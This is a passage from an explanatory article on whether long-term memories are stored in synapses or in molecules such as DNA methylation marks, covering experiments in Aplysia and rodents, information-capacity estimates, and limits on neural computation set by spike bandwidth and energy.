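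This turnover counts against the idea that particular contacts last as long as the memory. It is weaker evidence against the idea that memory is stored in the strength of a connection, because all the contacts in the dish joined the same two cells. If ten equal contacts connect two neurons, and four disappear while four equal ones grow, the connection's total strength stays the same. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* proposes more generally that an engram is a causal pattern that different physical parts can carry, and need not be one stable object. On that view, an engram could survive the replacement of individual contacts.

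Experiments on whole animals pose the more serious challenge. Chen and colleagues disrupted long-term sensitisation, the strengthened withdrawal reflex, with treatments that erase the synaptic changes in culture. The animals then behaved as if they had forgotten. But partial training was enough to bring the memory back, according to the summary of this result by Pearce, Cai and colleagues (2017) in *Role of protein synthesis and DNA methylation in the consolidation and maintenance*. Chen and colleagues suggest that the cell's nucleus may hold the surviving record.

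Sossin accepts that something outside the synapses survived, but doubts that it was the whole memory. Chemical marks in the nucleus might make a previously trained cell quicker to strengthen its synapses again. The new training would then supply the information about which synapses to strengthen. This explanation works well for sensitisation, since the animal only has to become more responsive, not recall a place or an interval.

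The experiment also did not rule out that changes survived at other synapses. The contact counts came from pairs of cells in a dish, but the memory returned in whole animals, which have many more synapses. Sossin notes that new contacts form readily in culture but appear in the animal only after training over several days.

Pearce and colleagues, from the same laboratory, found that partial training could also produce a long-term memory after they had disrupted the memory's initial formation. This extends the 2014 result but does not independently replicate it. David Glanzman, who led the laboratory, suggested that some memories might be recoverable in early Alzheimer's disease as long as the neurons are alive. A critic in Discover called this a gigantic leap beyond what the experiments had found.

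### Transferring sensitisation with RNA

If molecules hold a memory, moving them to another animal might move the memory too. In 2018 Bédécarrats and other members of Glanzman's laboratory tried this with RNA. They gave *Aplysia* five tail shocks at 20-minute intervals and five more a day later. The trained animals then contracted for about 50 seconds when touched, compared with about one second for untrained animals.

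The researchers extracted RNA from the nervous systems of trained animals and injected it into seven untrained ones. Seven others received RNA from untrained donors. A day later, the first group contracted for about 40 seconds on average, while the second group showed no such prolonged response. In a dish, RNA from trained donors made sensory neurons, but not motor neurons, more excitable. A drug that blocks DNA methylation prevented the behavioural effect.

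The control injections make it unlikely that RNA from just any *Aplysia* would have had the same effect. But a molecule can change behaviour without encoding what an animal experienced. RNA regulates genes, so RNA from a stressed animal might trigger the same heightened responsiveness in another, much as a hormone could. Transferring a learned interval or location would be much better evidence for a molecular code, because a general rise in excitability could not explain it. The groups were small and came from one laboratory, so the finding needs independent replication.

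The caution comes from earlier reports of memory transfer. In the 1960s James McConnell reported that flatworms learned faster after eating trained flatworms, and other researchers reported that RNA from trained rats could transfer learning to untrained ones. In 1966, 23 researchers jointly reported in *Science* that they had failed to reproduce the transfer in rats, and the field lost most of its credibility. The *Aplysia* experiment used a simpler behaviour and a well-studied group of neurons, but other laboratories still need to repeat it.

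### From a molecular code to particular synapses

Even if molecules in the nucleus held a detailed memory, the cell would still have to use it. Sossin argues that nobody has proposed a realistic mechanism for decoding a series of molecular switches into specific synaptic weights, and he doubts that one could exist. A computer does this easily because every stored weight has an address and a circuit that can reach it.

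A neuron with 10,000 synapses would need log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, to specify one of them, more bits to specify its target strength, and a way to deliver the right molecules to it. Synaptic tagging is a partial solution. Recently active synapses acquire a chemical tag that captures proteins the cell sends out widely. But the tag, not the nucleus, determines which synapse changes, and tags last a few hours at most.

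Sossin therefore proposes that the synapses that hold memories contain distinctive groups of molecules, which act as much longer-lasting tags. Gene expression would supply the proteins that maintain these tags. Chemical marks in the nucleus could then be necessary for a memory without recording its details.

His objection is strongest for memories that depend on which of a cell's inputs matter. It is weaker for the Purkinje cell, which does not need to convert its stored interval into thousands of separate weights. An input triggers the cascade, which determines when the cell pauses. Anyone who claims that molecules are the main store for all memories would have to show that similar mechanisms can represent faces, places and words.

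Gershman's synthesis puts a generative model in molecules and an inference model in synapses. Bayes' rule, which says how likely a hidden cause is, given some evidence, helps to show the difference:

p(cause | evidence) = p(evidence | cause) × p(cause) / p(evidence)

Suppose an animal is in danger 20% of the time and hears a certain tone in 90% of dangerous situations, but in only 10% of safe ones. When the tone sounds, the probability of danger is

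(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69.

Here the molecules would store 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, and the synapses would store weights that let a network respond to the tone as if the probability of danger were about 0.69. The network would then not have to repeat the calculation every time.

The synthesis could explain why learning changes synapses even if the basic facts are stored elsewhere. It also fits the return of memory in *Aplysia*, because erasing the synaptic changes would remove the quick response but leave a model from which the animal could rebuild it. However, Sossin's combination of nuclear marks and synaptic storage explains the same result without a stored model.

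Testing a memory with more specific content could help decide between them. Researchers could train an animal on an interval, reverse the synaptic changes and then give it reminders that do not contain the interval. If the original timing returned, some other store must have held it, because a general readiness to learn would not specify the interval.

The synthesis still has to explain how molecular records could change synapses. Cells might convert the records into spikes, which would then retrain the synapses through ordinary plasticity. No molecule would then have to identify a particular synapse. But the cells would need a mechanism for producing the right spikes from the stored record, and for most kinds of memory nobody has found one.

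### What neuroscientists think

In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked 312 neuroscientists how the brain stores long-term memories. Thirty-three had published on engrams or related topics, and 279 came from the abstract lists of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. The response rate was 12.1% for the first group and 7.3% for the second, and about three-quarters of respondents finished the survey, so the sample may not represent the whole field.

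On the main question, 70.5% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that long-term memory lies primarily in lasting changes in neuronal connectivity and synaptic strength, "rather than in molecular or subcellular details". This is a clear majority for the synaptic account, but well short of the "clear consensus" claimed in a 2016 review. The question's wording also combines the pattern of connections with their strength, and the MIT experiment suggests that these may play different roles.

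Respondents disagreed more about which measurements would be needed to read a memory from a static snapshot of a brain. Most thought the measurements would have to include the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules, and most thought atomic detail was unnecessary. This can be consistent with the answer about synapses, because synaptic strength itself depends on which receptors are present and how many. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues compare memory with genetics, where triplets of DNA bases specify the parts of a protein. Memory researchers have not agreed on an equivalent unit.

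In the same survey, 45.6% of respondents agreed that a snapshot that included biomolecules could in principle reveal at least one specific memory, and 32.1% disagreed. When respondents could choose what else might be necessary, 46.5% selected recordings of changing neural activity.

The median estimate was a 41% chance that a brain preserved with chemical fixatives and deep cooling would retain enough information to decode some long-term memories. The answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so few people gave answers near the median. The median was 30% among the engram researchers and 50% among the COSYNE group, but the difference was not statistically significant because there were so few engram researchers.

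The median estimate of the chance that such a brain could support an emulation that reproduced the animal's memories was 40%, rising to 62% if researchers could also record from the animal's cells before preserving its brain. The median respondent gave an emulation even odds of existing by about 2045 for the worm *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. Some respondents who favoured synaptic storage commented that the question could "go either way" or that their answer was "wild speculation".

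## DNA methylation as a possible store of memory

Most of the neuroscientists in that survey placed long-term memory at synapses. According to *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, if neurons store some memories inside the cell instead, the most likely place is the pattern of methyl groups on their DNA. These marks are compact, take little energy to maintain, and sit on a molecule that a neuron keeps for life. There is good evidence that animals need DNA methylation to form some memories, weaker evidence that they need it to keep them, and almost no evidence that the pattern of marks records what an animal learned.

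### Adding, removing and copying a methyl group

A methyl group is one carbon atom with three hydrogen atoms. Enzymes called DNA methyltransferases, or DNMTs, attach it to cytosine, one of the four DNA bases. Methylated cytosine still pairs with guanine, so methylation does not change the DNA sequence. Some proteins bind poorly to methylated DNA, while others, such as MeCP2, bind to it and can keep a gene inactive.

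Most methylation in mammals is at CpG sites. Because C pairs with G and the two strands of DNA run in opposite directions, a CG on one strand always faces a CG on the other. Each site therefore has two cytosines that can carry a methyl group. The enzymes DNMT3A and DNMT3B methylate unmethylated sites, though neurons have very little DNMT3B. DNMT1 maintains the pattern by adding the missing methyl group to sites that have one on only one strand. When a cell divides, each daughter cell gets one old strand and one new, unmethylated strand, and DNMT1 copies the pattern from the old strand to the new one.

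Removing DNA methylation takes several steps. TET enzymes oxidise methylcytosine to hydroxymethylcytosine, and then oxidise it twice more. *Epigenetic editing approaches maturity* (2026) explains that a repair system then cuts out the more oxidised forms and replaces them with plain cytosine. Hydroxymethylcytosine makes up 15% to 40% of the cytosines at a neuron's CpG sites, compared with 3% in other cells, according to *DNA methylation*, a set of notes on a lecture by the biologist Tessa Bertozzi. The high level in neurons could mean that they are constantly removing methylation, or that hydroxymethylcytosine is a stable mark in its own right.

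Griffith and Mahler argued in *DNA Ticketing Theory of Memory* (1969) that nerve cells could plausibly store memory in coded form in their DNA. In 1984 Francis Crick looked for a way that a memory could outlast the molecules that store it, as Lisman did a year later. Crick imagined a molecule with two matching halves, each of which can carry a chemical mark. When the cell replaces one half, an enzyme marks the new half only if the remaining half has a mark. *DNA methylation-mediated control of learning and memory* (2011) notes that the enzyme DNMT1 treats the two strands of a CpG site in the way Crick described.

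Some invented rates show how much this helps. Suppose a methyl group lasts ten years on average, and DNMT1 takes one day to restore a missing one. The site loses its mark completely only if the second methyl group disappears during that day:

2 × (1/10 per year) × (1/3,650) ≈ 1 complete loss per 18,000 years.

Without DNMT1, a site would lose both methyl groups after about 15 years on average. But DNMT1 protects only against losing one methyl group at a time. It doesn't stop TET enzymes from removing the methyl groups on both strands, or DNMT3A from methylating a site that should be unmethylated.

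In 1999 Robin Holliday suggested how neurons might use such a site. In his proposal, the signal the animal has to remember switches certain sites in a neuron from methylated to unmethylated, or the reverse. The neuron then fires when the same signal returns, while a neuron that never received it stays silent.

It is uncertain whether natural methyl marks last long enough to store memories. Discover's *Neurons Alter DNA All Day, Every Day* describes experiments in which adult mouse neurons constantly added and removed methyl groups, which surprised researchers who had thought the pattern became permanent during development. But *Epigenetic editing approaches maturity* reports that a gene-silencing tool called CHARM, which recruits the cell's own DNMT3A to a chosen gene, has a lasting effect in mouse neurons. The tool may also cause the cell to pack the DNA tightly, which would keep TET enzymes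 out. So neurons can preserve some methyl marks but may not preserve all of them.

### From a spike to a mark and back to firing

For DNA methylation to store a memory, a neuron's electrical activity must change the methylation, and the methylation must then affect how the neuron fires. Strong activity raises calcium in the nucleus. The review *DNA Methylation* (2025) describes how this calcium controls the gene for DNMT3A2, one form of the enzyme DNMT3A. The newly made enzyme methylates some sites, while TET enzymes start the removal of methyl groups from others. This changes how often the cell transcribes the affected genes, and therefore how much it has of various channels, receptors and signalling enzymes. As a result, the neuron may respond differently to the same input. Activity can also reduce the amount of DNMT3A, because signals through some NMDA receptors make the cell break down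 another form of the enzyme, DNMT3A1.

Experiments on rats and mice have timed several of these steps. *Structural, Synaptic, and Epigenetic Dynamics of Enduring Memories* reports a rise in the RNA for DNMT3A and DNMT3B half an hour after training, and Scientific American's *How to Make—or Break—Memory* describes the first changes in methylation within an hour.

| Step | Approximate time after the activity |
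|---|---|
| Calcium rises in the nucleus | Seconds to minutes |
| RNA for the DNMT3 enzymes rises | 30 minutes |
| Methylation changes at the first genes, and the cell copies them more or less often | 1 hour |
| Methylation changes at slower genes | Up to 1 day |
| Protein levels change, and with them the cell's response to input | Hours to days |

Protein levels can lag well behind, because silencing a gene does not remove the protein that the cell has already made. Suppose methylation halves the production of a synaptic protein that has a half-life of three days. After t days, the amount of protein is

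50% + 50% × 2^(−t/3)

of the original, which is 90% after one day and 75% after three. An animal can remember a shock a few minutes after it happens, so something faster than methylation must hold the memory at first.

Lister and Mukamel (2015), in *Turning over DNA methylation in the mind*, point out that nobody knew how neural activity directs the enzymes to particular places in the genome. Without such targeting, a cell could still use methylation to increase the expression of a set of plasticity genes, but it could not store a specific fact.

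### Is methylation needed to form a memory?

An animal might need methylation to form a memory or to maintain one, or the methylation marks might encode the memory's content. Giving a drug that alters methylation just after training tests whether methylation is needed to form the memory, and giving it weeks later tests whether methylation is needed to maintain it. To show that methylation encodes content, researchers would have to change the pattern of marks and find that the animal remembered something different. Lister and Mukamel similarly distinguish a permissive role, in which gene regulation supplies the parts that synapses need, from an instructive role, in which it stores information about particular patterns of activity.

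Most of the experiments use contextual fear conditioning, the same training with foot shocks in a box that the MIT group used. Miller and Sweatt (2007), in *Covalent Modification of DNA Regulates Memory Formation*, trained rats this way and infused a DNMT inhibitor into the hippocampus immediately afterwards. A day later the rats did not freeze. They learned normally when trained again, and rats given the drug six hours after training remembered the shock, so the drug had not just damaged the hippocampus or made the rats unable to freeze.

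Miller and Sweatt also looked at two genes in the hippocampus. Training increased methylation of the gene for PP1, a protein that suppresses memory, and reduced its transcription. It had the opposite effects on *reelin*, a gene that promotes synaptic plasticity. The inhibitor prevented the change at PP1. But methylation in the hippocampus returned to normal within a day, well before the memory faded. *Epigenetic Mechanisms of Learning and Memory* (2020) describes this as contradicting the original hypothesis that methylation would be a stable correlate of memory. In the hippocampus, methylation seems to have been part of forming the memory.

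The drugs are a weak point because two of the most common, 5-azadeoxycytidine and zebularine, are thought to work only after the cell has built them into new DNA, and mature neurons do not divide. Lister and Mukamel suggest that these two might enter the DNA when the cell repairs it after removing a methyl group. A third drug, RG108, directly blocks the enzymes that methylate DNA and has also impaired memory in several experiments. In *Aplysia*, blocking methylation prevented RNA from transferring sensitisation.

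Genetic experiments mostly agree with the drug experiments. Of two studies that deleted *Dnmt3a* from the forebrain of mice, one found impaired long-term memory and the other found no effect. Mice without the enzyme TET1 had difficulty learning that a box was no longer dangerous, and mice with too much TET1 in the hippocampus formed poorer long-term memories. Memory seems to need both the addition and the removal of methyl groups.

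Knockouts and drugs affect every neuron they reach, but Gulmez Karaca, Kupke and colleagues (2020), in *Neuronal ensemble-specific DNA methylation strengthens engram stability*, changed only the neurons that had been active during learning. They gave mice an extra gene for DNMT3A2 in the dentate gyrus, controlled by a DNA region that neural activity switches on. After fear conditioning, the recently active neurons, about 5% of the total, made extra DNMT3A2 for two or three days.

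These mice froze more than controls in the training box, but not in a different one. They also reactivated more of the original neurons when they recalled the shock. Giving extra enzyme to a similar number of randomly chosen neurons made no difference to memory. The increase in freezing was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), so the much clearer reactivation result is better evidence. In cultured neurons, the extra enzyme changed methylation in 224 regions of the genome, many of them near genes for building and adjusting synapses.

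This is good evidence that methylation in the right cells can strengthen a memory as it consolidates. It is also mild evidence against the idea that the marks encode the memory's content. The researchers supplied more enzyme but did not control where on the DNA it acted. If the marks were a precise code, adding more at uncontrolled sites would be expected to corrupt it, but the memory grew stronger and remained specific to one box. That specificity more likely came from which neurons took part and how they were connected.

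### Is methylation needed to keep a memory?

In rodents, fear memories depend less on the hippocampus and more on the prefrontal cortex as weeks pass. In 2010 Sweatt's group looked for methylation changes in the prefrontal cortex. Rats had more methylation at the gene for calcineurin, an enzyme that restrains memory, a day after fear conditioning but not an hour after. The increase was still present at 30 days. It did not appear in rats that received shocks without time to learn about the conditioning box, or in rats that saw the box without shocks, so it reflected the association between the box and the shocks.

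The group then infused DNMT inhibitors into the anterior cingulate cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, about a month after training. All three inhibitors, including RG108, made the rats freeze less when they returned to the box. The same treatment one day after training, before the memory had come to depend on this region, did not impair the memory then or a month later. This is the best evidence that methylation helps to maintain a memory, because the memory had formed weeks before the infusion.

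But the researchers tested the rats soon after the last infusion, so the drug could have blocked access to the memory without destroying it. *DNA Methylation Inhibition Reversibly Impairs the Long-Term Context Memory Maintenance in Helix* (2023) describes a memory loss that could be reversed, in snails that had learned to expect shocks in one place. After an injection of RG108, they no longer distinguished it from a safe place, unless they then spent 20 minutes in the dangerous place without shocks. Testing over the next two days restored the memory, apparently because the tests acted as reminders, but without reminders in the first day or two, the loss was permanent.

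Something other than the blocked methylation must have preserved the snails' memory long enough for a reminder to restore it. Methylation might maintain a record stored elsewhere, which decays without it. Alternatively, the drug might have left most of the existing methyl marks in place, since blocking the enzymes that add marks does not remove old ones. In that case, the record could still be in the DNA.

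Researchers who survey the whole genome don't have to guess which genes matter. In one such survey, reviewed by Lister and Mukamel, Guo and colleagues sampled about 220,000 CpG sites in mouse brain cells and found that about 1.4% gained or lost methylation after neural activity or exercise. Rashi Halder and colleagues examined the hippocampus and cortex of mice before fear conditioning, then an hour and four weeks after it. They found changes in methylation at genes involved in plasticity, and the lasting changes were almost all in neurons. Their institute, DZNE, presented this in *New insights into the molecular basis of memory* (2015) as an unprecedented amount of evidence for methylation as the basis of long-term memory. The results are evidence that methylation changes when memories form and that some changes last, but the researchers did not alter the marks to test whether the memory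 changed too.

Such surveys can also miss a great deal. Suppose half the cells in a sample have a methyl group at a certain site, and learning adds one in a further 5% of cells. The average rises from 50% to 55%. If the researchers read the site 30 times, chance alone gives an error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 9 percentage points,

which hides the change. Lister and Mukamel note that learning-related changes of 5% to 10% are common in studies of single genes, and that reading a whole genome more than 30 times over was often too expensive. They saw sequencing of single cells as the way forward.

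Newer work does separate the neurons that were active during learning, but it doesn't measure methylation. Ke, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Memory encoding reprograms neuronal transcriptional responses via durable chromatin remodeling*, tagged these neurons in the prefrontal cortex of mice during fear conditioning, then measured gene activity and how open the DNA was to proteins one week and four weeks later. At one week, the DNA still showed traces of the recent activity. By four weeks, these had faded, and a different set of regions had opened or closed.

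The tagged neurons differed from their neighbours in the activity of only 108 genes when the mice were not recalling the shock, but during recall the two groups responded differently in 1,181 genes. The tagged neurons' response was often weaker, and Ke and colleagues propose that this protects old memories from interference by new ones. The mice froze about as much at one week as at four, so the memory at one week did not depend on the later changes. Those changes look more like a slow adjustment of how a neuron will learn than like the original record.

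### Editing one gene in the neurons that learned

In *Cell-type- and locus-specific epigenetic editing of memory expression*, Coda, Watt and colleagues (2025) changed the regulation of a single gene, *Arc*, which helps control synaptic plasticity. After fear conditioning in male mice, they targeted neurons in the dentate gyrus that had been active during learning. They used dCas9, a protein that attaches to a chosen stretch of DNA without cutting it, to carry either a repressor or an activator to the start of the gene.

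The repressor reduced freezing two days later, and the activator increased it in mice that had received only weak training. In mice that had visited the box without receiving a shock, the activator increased *Arc* RNA but not freezing, so it did not create fear by itself. The activator's effect on memory disappeared when the researchers later switched on a protein that detaches dCas9 from DNA. The repressor and activator still had their opposite effects when editing began four days after training, by which time the memory had passed its most fragile stage.

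The edited marks were acetyl groups on histones, the proteins that DNA wraps around, not methyl groups on DNA. Acetyl groups on histones tend to go with active genes. In cultured cells, the repressor reduced acetylation at position 27 of histone H3 near the start of *Arc*, and the activator increased it there and at position 14. In the mice, the repressor made the start of the gene less accessible. The repressor contains part of MeCP2, the protein that attaches to methylated DNA, but the paper reports no change in DNA methylation.

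The experiment therefore shows that the state of one gene in the right neurons can control how strongly a memory is expressed, but it is only indirect evidence about methylation. The gene's state also does not seem to specify which box is remembered, since the same setting of *Arc* would presumably strengthen the memory of any box in which those neurons had been active. *Arc* may matter less elsewhere in the brain. *CRISPR inhibition of activity-dependent Arc expression in the adult mouse brain* (2026) reports that repressing it had limited effects on plasticity in the visual cortex and in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward.

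### Do the marks encode what the animal learned?

The 2010 experiment on rats gives the most detailed look at the pattern of methylation after learning. The researchers sequenced a stretch of the calcineurin gene with 59 CpG sites, using about 400 copies from trained rats and about 400 from untrained rats. About 18% of the copies from trained rats had at least one methyl group, compared with 12% from untrained rats, and the methyl groups were scattered at random along the stretch.

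The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Do Genes Remember?*, concluded that the methylation marks reduced the amount of calcineurin but did not encode information themselves. In this account, the cells with less calcineurin probably formed the important connections. That is the simplest reading, but a mixture of cells would also look random if each cell stored different information. To tell the difference, researchers would need to read the pattern in single neurons and test whether it predicted what the animal had learned.

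Halder and colleagues suggested that methylation could be a sort of code for memory content, according to Neuroscience News' *A Molecular Basis for Memory*. This went further than their data, and they offered it as a subject for later study. A decade later, *Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* (2026) still describes the key epigenetic modifications in memory-bearing cells as unknown.

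Methylation may instead influence which neurons store a memory. *Writing the Engram* (2025) describes work by Odell and colleagues on stretches of DNA that are methylated in some neurons of the dentate gyrus and unmethylated in others of the same type. Extra DNMT3A increased methylation in these stretches and made the neurons more excitable and more likely to respond to a new experience. After mice explored a new place, the neurons that had responded had more methylation in these stretches than those that had not.

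If those differences existed before the experience, they cannot be a record of it. They would instead be differences in which neurons were ready to record it. The result also seems to conflict with that of Gulmez Karaca and colleagues, who found that adding extra DNMT3A2 to random dentate neurons before training did not make those neurons more likely to take part. The two experiments used different methods and perhaps different forms of the enzyme, which may explain the conflict.

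Purkinje cells would be well suited to testing the idea of a methylation code, because researchers can train them on a known interval. If cells trained at 150 and 300 milliseconds had consistently different patterns of methylation, and if editing one pattern into the other changed the timing of the pause, that would be evidence that methylation stores the interval.

### One nucleus for thousands of synapses

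Sossin's objection to molecular codes applies to methylation too, because a mark in the nucleus changes the supply of a protein to the whole cell. If three synapses have weights of 1, 2 and 4 millivolts and a mark makes the cell 50% more responsive, the weights become 1.5, 3 and 6 millivolts. The cell fires more easily but still responds most strongly to the same inputs.

Holliday's proposal has this problem because a neuron that has become more excitable will respond more to every signal that reaches it, including the remembered one. To respond only to the remembered signal, the neuron needs inputs that already distinguish that signal from others, and the processor view places that information in the synapses.

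One reply is that the unit of storage is the neuron rather than the synapse, so a memory would consist of which neurons carry the methylation mark. If 50 out of 1,000 neurons carry it, there are about 2²⁸² possible selections, so the choice could hold up to 282 bits. That is more than enough to label a memory, but recalling the memory would still depend on wiring that lets a cue activate the right 50 neurons.

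Another reply, Sossin's own, is that synapses hold the pattern and the nucleus helps maintain it. *DNA methylation-mediated control of learning and memory* presents a similar view. This explanation fits nearly all the methylation experiments, including the rats' loss of a month-old memory, but it means that methylation supports synaptic memory rather than storing the memory itself.

A more ambitious reply is that some proteins work only at certain synapses. If a methylation mark changed which variant of an adhesion protein the cell makes, and that variant stuck only to matching partner cells, one change in the nucleus would affect a particular set of connections. Halder and colleagues found the kind of change this mechanism needs: methylation could alter how cells edit the RNA of genes involved in synaptic wiring. The mechanism would let a neuron select classes of partner cells, but it could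 hardly select each of 10,000 synapses separately.

### How much information the marks could hold

The human genome has about 28 million CpG sites, and most cells have two copies of it, one from each parent. If every site is either methylated or not, the most that one neuron could store is

2 × 28 million = 56 million bits = 7 megabytes.

Each site has two cytosines, but DNMT1 tends to make them match, so they count as one bit. The figure for mice is similar. Lister and Mukamel say that 220,000 sites are about 1% of the total, which implies about 22 million sites in one copy of the mouse genome.

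At 7 megabytes per neuron, methylation could store at most about 600 petabytes across the brain's 86 billion neurons. At 5 bits per synapse, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would hold 0.06 to 0.6 petabytes. The upper limit for methylation is therefore about 1,000 to 10,000 times the capacity of the synapses. Marks that rarely change would add this storage with hardly any extra operations per second.

Counting other forms of methylation raises the estimate above seven megabytes. If hydroxymethylcytosine counts as a third state, each CpG site holds log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits and the total rises to 11 megabytes. Neurons also methylate cytosines outside CpG sites. A human cell has about 2.4 billion of these cytosines, but only about 2% are methylated. A site that is almost always unmethylated holds little information, about 0.14 bits, but together these sites could hold around 40 megabytes. However, the non-CpG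 marks build up mainly as the brain matures, and the cell has no known way to copy them from one strand to the other.

All these figures depend on every site being free to vary with experience, but most sites are not. Methylation helps keep each cell's identity stable. It also silences transposons, stretches of DNA that make up about half the genome and can copy themselves to new places. If a neuron changed methylation at these sites to store memories, it would risk losing control of its genes.

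In a survey of many tissues and cell lines, only about 22% of CpG sites varied in methylation, and much of that variation distinguishes one type of cell from another. The 1.4% of sites that changed in Guo's experiment are therefore a better guide to what neural activity can alter. Neighbouring sites also tend to change together, because a cell usually regulates a stretch of DNA rather than a single base. The table uses blocks of ten sites for illustration and applies the 1.4% figure, which comes from mice, to human cells.

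| What can carry a memory | Capacity per neuron | Capacity of the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Every CpG site | 7 megabytes | 600 petabytes |
| The 22% that vary between tissues | 1.5 megabytes | 130 petabytes |
| The 1.4% that changed with activity | 98 kilobytes | 8 petabytes |
| The same 1.4%, in blocks of ten | 10 kilobytes | 0.8 petabytes |
| Synapses, at 5 bits each | 0.6 to 6 kilobytes | 0.06 to 0.6 petabytes |

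Two modest corrections remove most of methylation's advantage over synapses. The corrected figure could be too low, because one experiment on a sample of sites will not have found every site that experience can change. It could also be far too high. If a neuron could use only the 224 regions that Gulmez Karaca and colleagues found, and each acted as one switch, it could store 28 bytes.

Lister and Mukamel also object that methylation at individual sites in the frontal cortex is almost the same in adults who have had very different lives, so experience does not reshape the pattern on a large scale. Single neurons could still differ slightly, because the measurements average over millions of cells and small differences would cancel out.

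The cell must also read the marks, which it does mostly through the activity of its genes. If each of about 20,000 genes could be active at four distinguishable levels, their combined state would hold 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes, regardless of the number of methyl groups involved. Marks that affect a gene only under certain conditions could hold more, as suggested by the responses that Ke and colleagues saw only during recall. But a neuron would have to meet those conditions to retrieve the information, and many of its genes are needed to keep it alive.

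## Limits set by signalling bandwidth and energy

A neuron receives information about the rest of the brain through incoming signals, affects other cells mainly by firing, and uses energy for everything it does. Researchers can estimate its input, firing and energy use without knowing what the molecules inside it are doing. These estimates allow far more chemical steps than Bhalla's million per second, but fewer arithmetic operations than the largest network model of a single cell performs.

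### How much a spike can carry

Spikes are all-or-nothing, so a spike carries information mainly by when it arrives. Paul Christiano estimates how much in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*. Suppose a neuron fires about once a second, and the receiving cell registers the time to the nearest millisecond. The spike could have arrived in any of 1,000 slots, so its timing carries

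log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits.

Timing to the nearest microsecond would give a million slots and 20 bits. A thousandfold gain in precision therefore only doubles the information.

The firing rate matters more. If each one-millisecond slot contains a spike with probability p, independently of the others, the information per slot is at most

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If time is divided into one-millisecond slots, a neuron that fires once per second on average has a 0.001 probability of spiking in each slot. Each slot can then carry 0.0114 bits, which gives about 11 bits per second. About 10 of those bits come from the slots with spikes, and the rest come from the empty slots. At one spike every ten seconds, the neuron can send only 1.5 bits per second. These are upper limits, because real spike times are noisy and many spikes fail to release any neurotransmitter.

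### From communication to computation

Christiano used the figure of 10 bits to estimate the brain's internal traffic. About 100 million axons cross the corpus callosum, the bundle that joins the brain's two halves, and they make up a significant fraction of the length of all axons. At 10 bits per second each, they carry

10⁸ × 10 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 10⁸ bytes per second.

Allowing for the other long axons, he estimates that long-distance traffic is at most about 10⁹ bytes per second. He estimates 10¹¹ bytes per second for short-distance traffic, in which each neuron can reach about 10 million neighbours. That is close to what 10¹¹ neurons would send at 10 bits per second each. He expects glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and diffusing chemicals to add little, because the brain would be unlikely to use so much energy and space on axons if it had a better channel.

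He then reasons from communication to computation. If two computers match on the one feature you can measure, your best guess is that they match on the others too. Carlsmith compares this to guessing that two bakers whose cheesecake crusts are equally good also make equally good fillings. The V100, a graphics processor from 2017, moves 10¹² bytes per second to and from its own memory, 10 times the brain's figure, and 3 × 10¹¹ to other chips, 300 times the brain's figure. Without other evidence, you would guess that the brain performs no more than the V100's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

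The guess depends heavily on which feature you compare. Storing the brain's synaptic weights at one byte each would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, so a comparison of memory suggests that the brain computes thousands of times more than one V100. The guess also depends on the machine, because older processors did less arithmetic for each byte they moved.

AI Impacts, a research group, estimated the brain's communication performance in traversed edges per second, or TEPS. In the standard test, a program starts at one point in a large random network and follows links outwards until it has reached every point it can. The score is the number of links it follows per second. Most of the work is fetching data from unpredictable places, so the score depends much more on communication than on arithmetic. AI Impacts treated neurons as points, synapses as links and each spike through a synapse as one traversal,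 and estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ TEPS.

Eight leading supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. Applying that ratio to the brain gives at least a hundred times as much computation as the V100 comparison suggests. Larson told Open Philanthropy that TEPS might be a useful alternative to FLOP/s, since the speed of moving data often limits brain simulations. But TEPS count only traffic between cells, so a neuron full of computing molecules would score the same as a simple threshold unit with the same synapses and firing rate.

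Christiano also argues that communication and computation complement each other, so a designer with limited resources should devote a good deal to both. A brain that did an enormous amount of computation inside its cells but had little bandwidth between them would work better if it shifted resources towards axons. This is a reason to doubt that neurons do very large amounts of internal computation, as long as such computation uses enough resources to compete with axons.

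Chemistry may be too cheap for that. One spike in the human cortex, including its effects at synapses, costs about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the cell's main energy carrier, according to an estimate by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie that Carlsmith cites. Attaching one phosphate group to a protein uses one ATP. If each of Bhalla's million steps per second uses one, a neuron that gave them all up would need

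2.4 × 10⁹ ÷ 10⁶ = 2,400 seconds, or 40 minutes,

to save enough for a single extra spike. The balance argument therefore weighs against internal computation on the scale of the cell's whole energy budget, but hardly against Bhalla's rate.

### Does a narrow output mean simple processing?

A neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, each delivering one spike per second, receives 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second and sends about 10. Several experts told Carlsmith that limits like these suggest a fairly simple relation between a neuron's input and its output.

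In general, limits on how many bits a neuron can receive and send need not limit how much it computes. RSA-240 is a 240-digit number that is the product of two primes. A neuron could receive its roughly 800 bits in less than a tenth of a second. It could send either prime, about 400 bits, in 40 seconds, and the other prime follows by division. Finding the primes took the equivalent of about 900 years on one 2.1 GHz processor core. Christiano gives an example with only one bit of output, which is deciding whether any choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Computer scientists broadly agree that the hardest cases with n variables take close to 2ⁿ steps.

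The brain as a whole also has a narrow output. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) estimates the information rate of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second and the capacity of the senses at gigabits per second, a ratio of about 100 million. A narrow output therefore does not imply simple processing, because the whole brain would then have to be simple.

Still, neurons do not seem to factor numbers, and Carlsmith suspects that a good version of the argument exists. Noise may supply part of one. Factoring requires every digit of the input to be right. If each of 800 bits arrived correctly 99% of the time, all 800 would be correct only

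0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03%

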